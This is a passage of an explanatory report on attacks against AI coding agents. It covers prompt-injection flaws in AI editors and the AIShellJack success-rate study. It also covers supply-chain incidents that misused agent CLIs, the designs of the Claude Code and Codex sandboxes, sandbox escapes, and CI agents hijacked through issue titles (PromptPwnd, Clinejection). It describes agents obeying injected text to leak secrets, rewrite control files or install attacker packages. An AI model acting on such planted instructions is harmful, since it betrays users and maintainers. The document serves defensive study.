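Marzouk's work on Copilot was part of a six-month research project. In December, he disclosed more than 30 flaws, 24 of which had CVE numbers by then. He called them IDEsaster, a pun on IDE (integrated development environment, a code editor with tools for building and testing software). The Hacker News (2025) lists Cursor, Windsurf, Kiro, GitHub Copilot, Zed, Roo Code, Junie and Cline among the affected products. Marzouk said he had found attacks that worked on every AI editor he tested.

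The attacker first had to get text into the agent's context, for instance through a web address that the user pasted, a README, a connected tool or even a file name. The agent then took an action that needed no approval, usually writing a file. Finally, an ordinary feature of the editor acted on that file. This last step was new. Earlier attacks had exploited a faulty tool or changed the agent's own configuration, whereas these used editor features that had been safe for years.

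One group of attacks stole data by having the agent read a sensitive file, then write another file that referred to an address on the attacker's server. The editor automatically fetched that address to check the file's format, and the request carried the stolen data. The agent never contacted the network, so an approval prompt on its web tools would not have appeared.

Two other groups of attacks ran code. In one, the agent changed an editor setting that names a helper program, so that the editor started the attacker's program instead. This affected Copilot, Cursor, Roo Code and Zed. In the other, the agent overrode the editor's settings by changing a file that describes a multi-folder workspace. This affected Copilot, Cursor and Roo Code. Both groups depended on the agent being able to write files without approval, which was the default for files inside the project. The user didn't have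 to click anything or reopen the project.

Many of the flaws received CVE numbers and individual fixes, while Anthropic addressed the reports about Claude Code with a security warning. Marzouk advised developers to use AI editors only with trusted projects, and advised vendors to run commands in a sandbox and give each tool as few permissions as possible.

Marzouk argued that vendors "effectively ignore the base software" when they consider what an attacker might do. An editor feature that runs a program named in the settings is fairly safe if only the user can change the settings. It becomes dangerous when an agent that reads strangers' text can change them too, even if the feature's own code stays the same. Hardy's compiler became unsafe in much the same way.

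Some commands that seemed only to read files were also open to misuse. AWS's *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025), an October security bulletin from Amazon's cloud business, responded to reports by Embrace The Red about these two coding tools. The agents could run common commands for finding and displaying files without human confirmation. If a user had a chat open and the agent accessed a malicious file, an attacker could misuse those commands.

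### Files that control the agent

In CurXecute, the Copilot flaw and the code-execution attacks in IDEsaster, the vendors had restricted commands more tightly than file edits, which a developer can inspect and undo. The agent could therefore write to files that controlled what it or the editor was allowed to run.

Rehberger calls this a common design flaw in agents. He had described a similar flaw in the coding agent Amp a few days before his Copilot report. He also noticed that developers often use several agents on the same project, each with its own configuration files in the project folder. One agent could therefore loosen another's restrictions, even if it couldn't change its own.

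Asking for approval before an agent edits a sensitive file is sensible, but the vendor has to know which files are sensitive. Cursor overlooked the creation of new files, and Microsoft had to patch Copilot a second time for a different configuration file. Each extension, build tool or additional agent may add more such files. It would be safer to keep permission settings where the agent cannot write, and have software outside the model enforce that restriction. Even this would not protect the project's own code, which the agent must be able to edit and the developer will eventually run.

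The Rules File Backdoor doesn't fit the pattern. The agent in that attack wrote only ordinary product code, so protecting the configuration files would not have stopped it.

### AIShellJack: how often did the attacks work?

The disclosures showed that these attacks were possible, but not how often a model would carry them out. Liu and colleagues built a test system called AIShellJack to measure this. They wrote 314 malicious instructions covering 70 techniques from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of methods that real attackers use. They based the instructions on an open-source set of tests for Linux security software, removing openly hostile words such as "steal" and keeping neutral descriptions of each action. In most cases the model had to generate the commands itself.

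The team inserted each instruction into a rule file from the popular public collection. They used five rule files, each paired with a matching open-source project of 1,400 to 10,000 lines of code. A script then opened the project in the editor and asked the agent to reorganise the code according to the rules. It gave the agent three minutes and recorded every command that ran.

The tests used Cursor 1.2.2 and GitHub Copilot in VS Code 1.102. The team ran Cursor on all five projects in Auto mode, which chooses a model for the user. They also tested Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro in both editors on the TypeScript project. Anthropic and Google have since replaced these models, and both editors have changed considerably, so the results describe mid-2025 rather than the present.

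In Auto mode, between 66.9% and 84.1% of the attacks succeeded, depending on the project. The results for the TypeScript project were:

| Editor and model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Cursor, Auto mode | 83.4% |
| Cursor, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.9% |
| Cursor, Claude 4 Sonnet | 69.1% |
| Copilot, Claude 4 Sonnet | 52.2% |
| Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41.1% |

The paper also gives 76.8% for Gemini in Cursor, but its breakdown of failed attacks is consistent only with 73.9%. Gemini did worse than Claude in Cursor and better in Copilot, so the model alone can't explain the results. The harness evidently made a large difference, although the experiment doesn't show which part of it was responsible.

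The researchers turned on automatic approval and removed all limits on commands, so the figures show how often an agent would act on a malicious rule when nobody was checking, not how often an attack would get past an attentive user. The researchers defend this choice on the grounds that many developers work this way to save time.

The definition of success was also loose, because a program compared the commands the agent ran with the expected ones and could accept a partial match. To check the program's results, two researchers reviewed 339 of the 2,826 test runs by hand. They agreed with the program in 99.1% of cases, but found that only 89.6% of the successful attacks had carried out the whole malicious action. If that proportion holds across all the runs, the highest rate for complete attacks would be about 75%.

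Success varied with the attacker's goal. In Auto mode, 91.1% of attempts to explore the system succeeded, compared with 71.5% of attempts to gain higher privileges, 68.2% of attempts to obtain credentials and 62.7% of attempts to keep access for later. Attempts to send data out succeeded least often, at 55.6%, though only nine of the instructions tested this. Maloyan and Namiot's survey misreports these results, giving 84% as the rate for data theft and 41% as the rate for persistent access. These are actually the highest and lowest overall rates for different projects, editors and models.

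When attacks failed, the agent had usually run either no commands or only those the real task needed. Copilot with Gemini ran only the needed commands in 44.9% of tests. Agents that started a malicious action nearly always finished it. Incomplete attempts made up less than 3% of tests for every combination of assistant and model.

In a smaller experiment, the team tried 20 of the instructions with different requests from the user. Between 15 and 19 succeeded with each request, even when the user asked for something unrelated and didn't mention the rules, because Cursor still found and read the rule file. The wording of the attack mattered far more than the user's request. One version succeeded in none of the 20 tests and another in only one, while three others succeeded in 15 to 19. An average over many attacks can therefore make it hard to see how much success depends on the attacker's skill,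 and an attacker can test several wordings before using one.

Removing the agent's command-line access gave little protection, because the agent could write the harmful commands into the project's source code instead. The resulting file contained the malicious code in 277 of 314 tests (88.2%). As with the Rules File Backdoor, the remaining safeguard was a person reading the code.

### Intruders who used coding agents

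All of these attacks were demonstrations by researchers. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency had recorded no exploitation of CurXecute as of 5 August, according to MITRE's *CVE-2025-54135* (2025), and none of the Copilot flaw as of 13 August, according to MITRE's *CVE-2025-53773* (2025). The agency made both assessments within days of the flaws becoming public, so they don't rule out later exploitation.

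Real intruders did use coding agents in 2025. In the two best-known incidents, they first got their own code into software that developers trusted, and that code then called an agent. Neither incident involved leaving instructions for an agent to find during its work.

The first incident involved Amazon Q, Amazon's coding assistant. Johnivan (2025) reports in *Hacker Exposes Amazon Q Security Flaws Using Covert Code* that an intruder added code to the public repository for its VS Code extension on 13 July, and that Amazon included the code in version 1.84.0 four days later. JFrog's *Amazon Q VS Code Extension Compromised with Malicious Code* (2025) explains that the added code started Amazon's command-line agent with a prompt to wipe the user's machine and cloud resources.

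AWS found that the intruder had used an access token to make the change. The malicious code passed through Amazon's release process and reached users, but a syntax error by the intruder kept it from running, and AWS says that it changed nothing in customers' systems. The company replaced the credentials, removed the code and released version 1.85.0. The intruder told 404 Media, which broke the story in *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent*, that they wanted to expose the company's "security theater".

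In the second incident, which was plainly criminal, attackers published malicious versions of Nx, a tool for building software, on 26 August. *Nx npm Packages Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Weaponizing AI CLI Tools* (Gooding, Brown and van der Zee, 2025) reports that Nx had 4.6 million weekly downloads on npm. Snyk's *Weaponizing AI Coding Agents for Malware in the Nx Malicious Package* traces the attack to a change two days earlier in the project's automated builds, which sent its npm publishing token to the attackers.

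The malware stole login keys, access tokens and cryptocurrency wallets. It also looked for the command-line versions of Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q, and told any it found to list sensitive files. *Malicious Nx Packages Used in Two Waves of Supply Chain Attack* describes how it then uploaded the stolen data to public GitHub repositories, where others could find it. Kurmi (2025), of the security company StepSecurity, says the packages stayed online for just over five hours and may have exposed thousands of developers. Kurmi calls the attack the first documented case of malware using AI command-line tools in this way.

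The attackers got in through the malicious package, not through the agents. The package ran on developers' machines with their privileges, so even developers who had never installed an agent could lose their keys. An agent could save the attackers some work, since they could describe the files they wanted in English instead of listing every possible location. But ordinary malware has long been able to search a disk, so the attack would probably have done much of the same damage without any agents.

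## From late 2025: sandboxes built on the operating system

In most of the 2025 attacks, an approval prompt was the last safeguard between a hijacked agent and the user's machine. Unlike a prompt, a sandbox enforced by the operating system can block an action no matter what the model proposed or the user clicked. Anthropic added one to Claude Code in October 2025. OpenAI's Codex already had one on macOS and Linux, and its engineers were starting to build one for Windows.

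### Approval fatigue

*Approval fatigue* is the tendency to stop reading approval prompts after clicking through many of them. Before the sandbox, Claude Code asked for approval before nearly every edit or command, though it allowed a few harmless commands automatically. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*, which introduced the sandbox, warned that constant clicking slowed developers down and made them less careful about what they approved.

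Newer figures support the warning. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission prompts, slightly more than the 93% the company reported earlier. Most commands are routine and deserve approval, so a high rate doesn't prove carelessness. But the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude shows them before starting a task, so they do push back when they are paying attention.

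In an experiment that tested this more directly, a research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in a prepared environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

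The testers weren't working on their own machines, so they had less to lose than a real developer. Anthropic also published the result to justify its decision to let a classifier review actions in place of the user. The classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Still, a 5% refusal rate is so low that the prompt would look like a weak safeguard even after a large correction.

Many users had already stopped answering permission prompts. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips them. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval. Many of these rules let the agent run any script through an interpreter, which comes close to allowing everything.

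With a sandbox, the user approves a boundary once, and the agent works inside it without asking. Anthropic reported that this reduced permission prompts by 84% in its internal use, but it gave no sample size or time period.

The 84% figure measures the reduction in interruptions, so it doesn't show how many attacks the sandbox stopped. A sandbox with very loose limits would remove at least as many prompts without protecting anyone. Fewer prompts might make people read the remaining ones more carefully, as the drop from 17% to 5% suggests, but Anthropic didn't test that. The best evidence that sandbox limits stop attacks is still the benchmark by Zhu and colleagues, in which blocking the network prevented nearly all the effects of malicious installation and validation steps.

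### How Claude Code runs a command in the sandbox

On macOS, Claude Code uses *Seatbelt*, which is built into the operating system. Seatbelt starts a program with a list of rules, and the system checks the program's file and network operations against them. On Linux, Claude Code uses *bubblewrap*, a small tool that gives a program its own restricted view of the system through *namespaces*, the kernel feature that containers also use to separate groups of processes.

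With the sandbox on, Anthropic's documentation describes roughly this sequence:

1. The model proposes a shell command, and Claude Code starts it inside the boundary. Every program that the command starts is inside too.
2. If one of these programs tries to write a file, the operating system allows it only in the project folder, a temporary folder and any folders that the user has added.
3. If a program tries to use the network, it finds no direct route. On Linux, it runs in a network namespace with no connection to the real network. On macOS, Seatbelt blocks connections except the one to a *proxy*, a program that passes traffic on for others.
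4. The proxy runs on the same machine but outside the sandbox. It compares the name of each requested address with a list of permitted ones. The list starts empty, and a new address normally needs a decision from the user or from the classifier.
5. Claude Code returns the output to the model. If the sandbox blocked the command, Claude may ask to run it again outside.

Commands find the proxy through ordinary settings that many networked programs read. A program that ignores those settings fails to connect, even to a permitted address. This is the safe way to fail, but it breaks some legitimate tools, including most database clients.

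On Linux, users can add a filter using *seccomp*, a kernel feature that restricts which requests a program may make to the kernel. Claude Code uses it to block Unix sockets, which are channels between programs on the same machine. Blocking them matters because the program at the other end may have more privileges than the sandboxed command.

Permission rules evaluate a command from its text, before it runs. The operating system restricts the running program, so its limits hold even if a harmless-looking command does something unexpected. The same limits apply to an installation script three dependencies deep as to a command the model wrote.

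Anthropic also accounted for files that control the agent, the weak point in CurXecute and the Copilot flaw. The sandbox protects Claude Code's own settings, the editor's configuration folders, shell startup files, and Git's hooks and settings, even inside folders where commands may write. Users can't exempt individual files from this protection and can lift it only by turning off the file limits altogether.

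The protection also applies to files that don't exist yet. On Linux, Claude Code keeps an empty read-only file at the missing file's path while a command runs. Cursor's approval rule did not cover this case in 2025.

### Why each limit depends on the other

If Claude Code's sandbox limited file writes but not network access, a malicious installation script couldn't change anything outside the project, but it could read the developer's login keys and send them to the attacker. By default, sandboxed commands can read almost the whole disk, including files that hold credentials, because developers' tools need libraries and settings from many places.

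Users can block commands from reading chosen files, but Anthropic supplies no built-in list of credentials to protect. Someone who uses the sandbox with its default settings therefore relies on the network limit to keep their keys private.

If the sandbox limited the network but not files, the script couldn't send the keys out while it ran. But it could change a file that another program runs later, such as one that the shell runs whenever the developer opens a terminal. The attacker's code would then run outside the sandbox, with an ordinary network connection. The script could also escape if it were able to rewrite the settings that define the sandbox.

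Because the file and network limits depend on each other, even a small exception to one can weaken the other. If a user lets commands write to a folder containing programs that run outside the sandbox, the network limit has a gap too. A permitted network address can weaken the file limits if it lets data out. Anthropic advises checking how each exception to one limit affects the other, which is sound advice but demanding for someone who is just trying to finish a build.

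### What the Claude Code sandbox leaves out

The sandbox covers shell commands and the processes they start. Claude's built-in tools for reading files, editing them and fetching web pages run outside it and follow permission rules instead. Blocking sandboxed commands from reading a file therefore doesn't stop Claude from opening it with the file-reading tool, and the list of permitted network addresses doesn't limit the page-fetching tool.

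Hooks and local MCP servers also run outside the sandbox, with the user's full access. The sandbox can restrict a command that results from injected text, or a package's installation script, but not a hook in a project's settings that runs before the model has proposed a command.

Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* says that the shell sandbox isn't sufficient on its own for fully unattended work, and recommends running all of Claude Code inside a container or virtual machine, for example. Anthropic also offers *sandbox runtime*, a separate package that applies Seatbelt or bubblewrap to an entire program, so the file tools, hooks and MCP servers are sandboxed too. The package was still in beta in late 2026.

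The shell sandbox is off by default in versions up to at least 2.1.285, according to Anthropic's documentation, and the release notes that Anthropic (2026) published from 30 October to 10 November list no change to the setting. The sandbox isn't available on native Windows, so to isolate Claude Code, developers there have to run it in a container, a virtual machine or WSL2, Microsoft's system for running Linux inside Windows.

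Since 14 August 2026, new sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans have used the classifier by default. A typical subscriber who changes no settings therefore has a second model checking each action, but no operating-system limit on what an approved command can do. The classifier can block a harmful action that a sandbox would permit, such as deleting the project's own files. But it missed 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment, and without a sandbox nothing would have contained those.

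Turning on the sandbox doesn't guarantee that every command will run in it. If a required component is missing, Claude Code runs commands without the sandbox unless the user has set it to stop. Users can also exempt particular commands, or approve a blocked command to run again outside the sandbox. If an existing rule already allows the blocked command, it runs again without a prompt, so someone with a broad rule for an interpreter may never be asked to approve these reruns.

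The sandbox is weakest in the mode that skips prompts. In that mode, Claude Code lets sandboxed commands contact any address the user hasn't specifically blocked, and when the sandbox blocks a command, Claude Code reruns it outside the sandbox without asking. Stricter options close both gaps, but the user has to select them. People who skip prompts because they trust the sandbox could easily miss these gaps.

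Projects can supply sandbox settings too. Before version 2.1.285, a project could re-enable the option to rerun commands outside the sandbox even if the user had disabled it in their personal settings. Anthropic changed this so that projects can no longer override a user's decision to disable it. Organisations can also require the sandbox for every developer, and Claude Code then ignores project settings that would loosen it.

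Anthropic's original announcement said sandboxing ensured that even a successful prompt injection would be "fully isolated", but the current documentation correctly calls the sandbox a way to reduce risk and "not a complete isolation boundary".

### Codex: a sandbox that is on by default

In Codex, the *sandbox mode* determines what a command can do, and a separate *approval policy* determines when Codex has to ask for approval. OpenAI's *Sandbox* gives approval fatigue as the reason for the design, as Anthropic had, but Codex applies its sandbox automatically in the default permissions mode.

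Codex has three sandbox modes. In read-only mode, it can read files but needs approval to edit them or run commands. In workspace mode, it can edit files and run routine commands inside the project folder, and it asks before going beyond those limits. Full access removes the sandbox. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* says that Codex recommends workspace mode for folders under version control and read-only mode for others, presumably because version control makes an agent's changes easier to undo.

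In Codex's workspace mode, commands have no network access until the user approves a request or changes the configuration. This is stricter than a list of permitted addresses, and it would stop many ordinary tasks, such as downloading a package, until someone responded. If the user turns on network access to avoid these interruptions, commands can contact any address directly unless the user also enables a separate filter, which is off by default.

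Codex treats web search separately, and by default its search tool returns results from an index that OpenAI maintains instead of live pages. This makes it harder for an attacker to get new text to the agent, though OpenAI still tells users to treat the results as untrusted.

Like Claude Code, Codex protects some files inside the writable project folder. It makes Git's hidden folder and Codex's own configuration folders read-only. Within Git's folder, Claude Code protects only the hooks and settings and lets commands write the rest. Codex's rule is simpler and less likely to miss a file that needs protection, but it leads to extra approval requests when the agent needs to record its work in Git.

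The sandbox covers Codex's own file edits and the commands it starts, but not tools that the user connects from elsewhere. Codex always asks before using a connected tool for an action labelled as destructive, which helps only if the tool's author labelled the action correctly.

On macOS, Codex uses Seatbelt, as Claude Code does. On Linux, it first used *Landlock*, a kernel feature that lets an ordinary program give up access to parts of the file system for itself and anything it starts. Codex switched to bubblewrap in version 0.115 and now combines it with seccomp. The two products therefore use much the same components on both systems and differ mainly in coverage and defaults.

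Bubblewrap needs to create namespaces as an ordinary user, which some Linux distributions restrict for security reasons. Ubuntu has done so by default since version 24.04. For such systems, Anthropic describes an exception that covers only bubblewrap, while OpenAI describes turning off the restriction for the whole machine. Anthropic's approach seems better because developers shouldn't have to weaken a machine-wide protection to sandbox one program.

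Both sandboxes can also fail to start inside a container, which may block the kernel features they need. In that case, OpenAI advises letting the container provide the isolation and running Codex with full access inside it. A malicious project could then steal anything in the container, including the credentials for Codex, so OpenAI limits this advice to trusted projects.

### Building the Codex sandbox on Windows

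Sandboxing was harder on Windows. Wiesen writes in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* that Codex had no Windows sandbox in September 2025. Users had to either approve nearly every command, even ones that only read files, or give Codex full access.

OpenAI considered three existing Windows features. AppContainer confines an application strongly, but it suits applications whose needs are known in advance, and a coding agent may start almost any development tool. Windows Sandbox provides a disposable virtual machine, but Codex had to work with the developer's actual files and tools, and the Home edition of Windows doesn't include the feature. The third option was to mark the project folder as less trusted so that a restricted Codex could write there, but this would have let every other low-trust program on the machine write there too.

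The first prototype used *write-restricted tokens*. Windows attaches a token to each running program to record whose authority it has. A write-restricted token adds a second check on writes, so the program can change a file only if the user and at least one identity on a separate list both have permission to change it.

Codex created a new identity and gave it permission to write in the project folder, except in the protected folders. When a command tried to change a file elsewhere, the user would normally pass the first check, but the new identity would fail the second. This worked well for files and didn't require administrator rights.

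The network limits were much weaker. Setting up Windows Firewall requires administrator rights, so the prototype instead changed the settings that networked programs read, directing their traffic to an address where nothing was listening. This stopped common tools such as Git and package installers from connecting, as intended. But the limits were only "advisory", in Wiesen's word, because a program could ignore the settings and open its own connection.

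Claude Code also uses settings to steer programs towards its proxy, but the operating system blocks every other route, so a program that ignores the settings cannot reach the internet. In the Windows prototype, such a program could. The prototype could therefore block tools that followed the settings, but not an attacker's code. By the argument above, its file limits, though good, could not have kept the developer's keys private.

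A firewall rule would have fixed this, but Windows couldn't apply one to the sandboxed commands alone. Its firewall rules couldn't match the extra identity in a restricted token. A rule for the developer's account would also have blocked network access for everything else the developer was running, and a rule for a program such as Python would have blocked it for every use of Python.

OpenAI therefore stopped trying to avoid administrator rights. In the redesign, setup creates two local Windows accounts for running commands. Firewall rules block all outgoing traffic from one of them, and Codex uses the other when a command has network access. The write-restricted token remains, so the file limits work as before.

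One Windows user normally can't read another's personal folder, so many tools running under the separate sandbox accounts would have failed to find their files. Setup therefore gives those accounts permission to read the developer's folder and several system folders. This removes a protection that separate accounts provide by default. As on other systems, where Codex commands can also read almost anything, protecting the developer's secrets then depends on the network limit.

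Wiesen describes the version with separate accounts as the current one, though OpenAI still documents a configuration without administrator rights. For a developer choosing between the two, network access matters most, since it was the reason for the redesign.

### The two sandboxes compared

| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Default | Off | On |
| Native Windows | No sandbox | Sandbox available |
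| Where commands can write | Project folder, temporary folder and folders the user adds | The same in workspace mode; nowhere in read-only mode |
| What commands can read | Almost the whole disk, unless the user restricts it | Almost the whole disk, unless the user restricts it |
| Network access for commands | Each new address needs approval, except in the mode that skips prompts | None until the user approves or enables it |
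| The agent's own file edits | Outside the sandbox, under permission rules | Inside the sandbox's limits |
| Connected tools | Local MCP servers run with the user's full access | Tools enforce their own limits; Codex asks before actions labelled destructive |
| What the user can switch off | The whole sandbox, the file limits alone, or the sandbox for chosen commands | The whole sandbox, the network block alone, or the sandbox for chosen commands |

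Codex has the safer defaults, which matters because so many users choose whatever interrupts them least. The gap narrows once a user turns on Claude Code's sandbox, which can allow some network addresses and block others from the start, while Codex's basic setting allows all network access or none. Neither product offers much protection if the user chooses full access.

### Files that programs outside the sandbox trust

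Both products let an agent write in the project folder, because it couldn't work otherwise. The design assumes that a change inside the folder can't affect the rest of the machine. IDEsaster had already shown that editors may act on such changes automatically. An editor may look for the right version of a language, check the state of a Git repository or load a list of tasks, all outside the agent's sandbox.

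In July, Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel (2026) reported in *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* that this assumption could fail in practice. Their team at Pillar Security had spent months testing Cursor, Codex, Google's command-line agent Gemini CLI and Google's code editor Antigravity. They published seven findings. In four, which affected Cursor or Antigravity, the agent only had to write a file that a trusted program outside the sandbox would later run or act on.

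The other three worked differently. Antigravity's macOS sandbox blocked only the operations on a list, and the list was incomplete. Agents inside several products' sandboxes could reach a privileged background service that could do things the agents could not. Codex treated a command as safe because of its name, although the command's effects also depend on how the agent uses it.

Most of the vendors' responses were fixes. Cohen and colleagues list five of the seven findings as fixed:

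- Cursor fixed the three that affected it alone. Two of the fixes came in version 3.0.0, and one of those flaws has the number CVE-2026-48124.
- OpenAI fixed the problem with the supposedly safe command in Codex 0.95.0 and paid a bounty for a high-severity bug.
- The problem with the background service, which affected Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI, is also on the list of fixed issues.

The other two findings concerned Antigravity. Google accepted them as valid but lowered their severity, on the grounds that an attacker would first have to trick the user or get them to trust a project containing injected instructions. Google didn't patch either one, according to The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them*.

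Google is right that the attack needs this first step, which makes it harder than exploiting a flaw an outsider can trigger directly. But that is a weak reason to leave a sandbox unpatched, because a sandbox is meant to protect users when they have trusted the wrong project or a model has followed the wrong instruction.

Pillar sells software that monitors how programs on developers' machines use files written by agents, so it has a commercial interest in concluding that a sandbox isn't enough. Still, the fixes from Cursor and OpenAI are good evidence that the problem was real. The findings don't show how often attackers use such routes, and Claude Code was not among the four products.

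The problem of trusted files extends beyond the products where Pillar found it. Anthropic and OpenAI both protect a list of files that they know other programs will act on, but such a list can be incomplete, as Cursor and Microsoft found in 2025. An operating system enforces the list much more reliably than a prompt does, but it can't add files that were left out.

Cohen and colleagues recommend running such helper programs under the same restrictions as the agent where possible. This is better than extending the list, because nobody has to predict which file will matter. But the boundary then has to enclose much more than the agent's commands, and an editor confined this way may lose features that developers rely on.

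## From late 2025: agents started by issues, pull requests and webhooks

In most of the attacks described so far, a developer had opened a project or typed a request first. But maintainers, the people who run a project, set up some agents to start automatically whenever someone reports a bug or proposes a change. These agents do tedious work, such as labelling bug reports and giving new code a first review. This setup also lets a stranger decide when an agent runs and what it reads, usually with nobody watching.

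### From a stranger's issue to a running agent

GitHub Actions is GitHub's system for running automated jobs. A *workflow* is a file in the project that lists the events that start a job and the job's steps. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each publish a ready-made component, called an action, that adds their coding agent to a workflow. In *GitInject*, Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues (2026) searched GitHub in September 2026 and found about 30,300 workflow files that referred to Anthropic's action, 2,200 to OpenAI's and 1,600 to Google's.

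A job that sorts new issues might go like this:

1. A stranger opens an issue on a public project, for which they need only a GitHub account.
2. GitHub registers the event and starts the workflow that the maintainers set up for new issues.
3. A CI runner fetches the project's files and receives the secrets that the workflow needs. These usually include a token for acting on the project and a key that pays for the model.
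4. The workflow inserts the issue's title and text into the agent's prompt, or the agent fetches them itself.
5. The model proposes actions and the harness carries them out. Nobody is there to answer an approval prompt, so the maintainers have to decide in advance which tools the agent may use.
6. The agent posts its answer, normally as a public comment.

Such an agent has all three parts of Willison's lethal trifecta, and cutting off its outside communication is hard because posting a comment is part of the job.

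A *pull request* is a proposed change to a project's files. An outside contributor usually prepares it in a *fork*, their own copy of the project, and the maintainers then decide whether to merge it. An attacker can do more with a pull request than with an issue because it can supply files as well as text. GitHub withholds a project's secrets from jobs started by a fork's pull request, unless the maintainers choose a different trigger that supplies them. Some maintainers do this because they want an agent to review outside contributions automatically, and the agent needs a key to call its model.

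### What a webhook's signature proves

Teams that run an agent on their own server often learn about new issues through a *webhook*, a message that one service automatically sends another when an event occurs. The server has to accept messages from outside, which affects where in a network it should be placed. Anyone could send it a forged message, so services such as GitHub can sign their webhooks to let the server check that they are genuine.

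The service and the server share a secret key. Before sending a message, the service calculates a short code from the key and the message, and attaches the code as the signature. The server repeats the calculation. If the codes match, the message came from someone who holds the key, and nobody altered it on the way.

A webhook's signature covers all the text in the message, including text written by strangers. If an attacker opens an issue that contains malicious instructions, GitHub copies them into the webhook and signs it correctly, so a valid signature doesn't mean the text is safe for a model to read. The server should still check the signature, because otherwise an attacker could invent events or pretend that a maintainer had written them. The server can also use a verified message to identify the account that opened the issue, and start the agent only for people the team trusts.

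### December 2025: PromptPwnd

The security company Aikido drew wide attention to these workflows in December 2025. Daelman's *PromptPwnd* describes projects that inserted the text of issues, pull requests or change descriptions directly into a prompt, then gave the agent powerful tools and tokens.

One of them was Google's project for Gemini CLI, where an agent sorted new issues. The agent had a key for Gemini, an access token for Google Cloud and a GitHub token that could edit issues and pull requests. Google had limited it to four commands, for printing text and for viewing, editing and commenting on issues. Aikido wrote an issue about a broken login button and added instructions that looked like part of the project's instruction file. The agent then copied its secrets into the text of the issue.

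Aikido ran this test on a private copy of the project with test credentials, so no real secrets leaked. Google fixed the workflow within four days of the report. The attack didn't run the attacker's own code, and the short list of commands would have made that difficult. But an agent that holds secrets and can edit a public page can leak those secrets without any other tool.

Aikido reported that at least five Fortune 500 companies were affected, but it didn't name them and had confirmed a working attack for only some of the workflows it found. It also sells a product that scans for the problem. The Gemini CLI case is much better evidence, because Aikido published the details and Google changed the workflow.

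By default, Anthropic's and OpenAI's actions run only when the person who triggered them has permission to change the project, but each has a setting that lets anyone trigger it. When Anthropic's action was open to everyone, Daelman found it "almost always possible" to obtain a privileged GitHub token, even if the workflow kept the stranger's text out of the prompt, because Claude would fetch the text with its tools. OpenAI's action had a second setting that removed the agent's administrator rights on the runner, so a project using it was vulnerable only if it loosened both settings.

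Checks on who triggered an agent can have gaps. GMO Flatt Security found that one mode of Anthropic's action did not verify that the account behind an event belonged to a person, although another mode did. An attacker could exploit the missing check to start workflows meant for trusted people. Wiz's *The (In)security Landscape of AI-Powered GitHub Actions (Part 2/2)* reports other ways for outsiders to trigger AI actions that used non-default settings.

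### Clinejection: from an issue title to a tampered release

On 21 December 2025, less than three weeks after Aikido's report, Cline's developers added a workflow in which Claude sorted new issues. According to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), any GitHub user could trigger the workflow, and Claude could run shell commands.

The security researcher Adnan Khan noticed the problem within days. In *Clinejection*, Khan (adnanthekhan, 2026) explains that the workflow inserted each issue's title directly into the prompt. In a copy of the project, Khan used a title that led Claude Opus 4.5 to install a package whose installation script ran Khan's code. This worked in every attempt. Claude could not have inspected the script first, because the installer ran it automatically.

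Control of this job gave an attacker little access by itself. Its only secrets were a GitHub token that could read the code and write to issues, and the key for Claude. But the job shared a *cache* with the rest of the project. GitHub Actions uses caches to keep files from one job so that later jobs don't have to download them again. A nightly job that published a test version of Cline took some of its components from that cache. An attacker could replace those components, wait for the nightly job to run the replacements, and steal its publishing secrets.

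Anyone with those secrets could also publish Cline's normal releases. The two registries for its editor extension tie a token to the publisher, so a token for the test version also worked for the main one. On npm, both versions belonged to the same package. A stranger who wrote an issue title could therefore send an update to the users of a product that Cline said had been installed five million times.

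Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026 and tried several other contacts over the next five weeks, but got no substantive answer. After Khan published the details on 9 February, Cline removed the workflow within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials, but it deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one active. The next day, someone wrote to Khan anonymously and claimed to have working credentials. Khan forwarded the message to Cline, which replied on 11 February that it had revoked all the old tokens.

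On 17 February, someone used the surviving token to publish the unauthorised version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool. The only change was a script that installed OpenClaw, and the release was available for about eight hours. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) cites an estimate of 4,000 downloads. The number of affected developers was probably lower, since automated builds and repeated installations also count as downloads.

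Henrik Plate of the security company Endor Labs considered the impact low because the software isn't malicious and the script didn't start OpenClaw's background service (The Hacker News, 2026). Cline checked every release from the period and found no other unauthorised ones. Its editor extensions, which have far more users, were unaffected because Cline had replaced their tokens correctly.

How the thief got the token is less certain. Between 31 January and 3 February, Cline's nightly job failed in a way that resembled the traces left by a cache-attack tool Khan had written and published. Khan thought the issue-sorting agent was the most obvious way in but couldn't confirm it. A later investigation, *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, concludes that the attacker found Khan's test material online before Khan published the report, then used the prompt injection to steal the secrets.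 If that is right, a quick reply to Khan's first message would probably have prevented the theft.

Cline removed the issue-sorting agent and stopped using caches in jobs that handle publishing credentials. It also stopped using long-lived npm tokens and now publishes through a system that links each version to a particular workflow run. Cline's production release workflow had already required a maintainer's approval, but someone with a stolen token could publish without going through that workflow.

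Cline concluded that letting a model run shell commands while it reads untrusted text in CI is "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access". This is a good rule for deciding which tools such an agent should have. A better model might have refused the instructions in Khan's title, but the project would still have depended on the model to refuse every other malicious title.

### April 2026: Comment and Control

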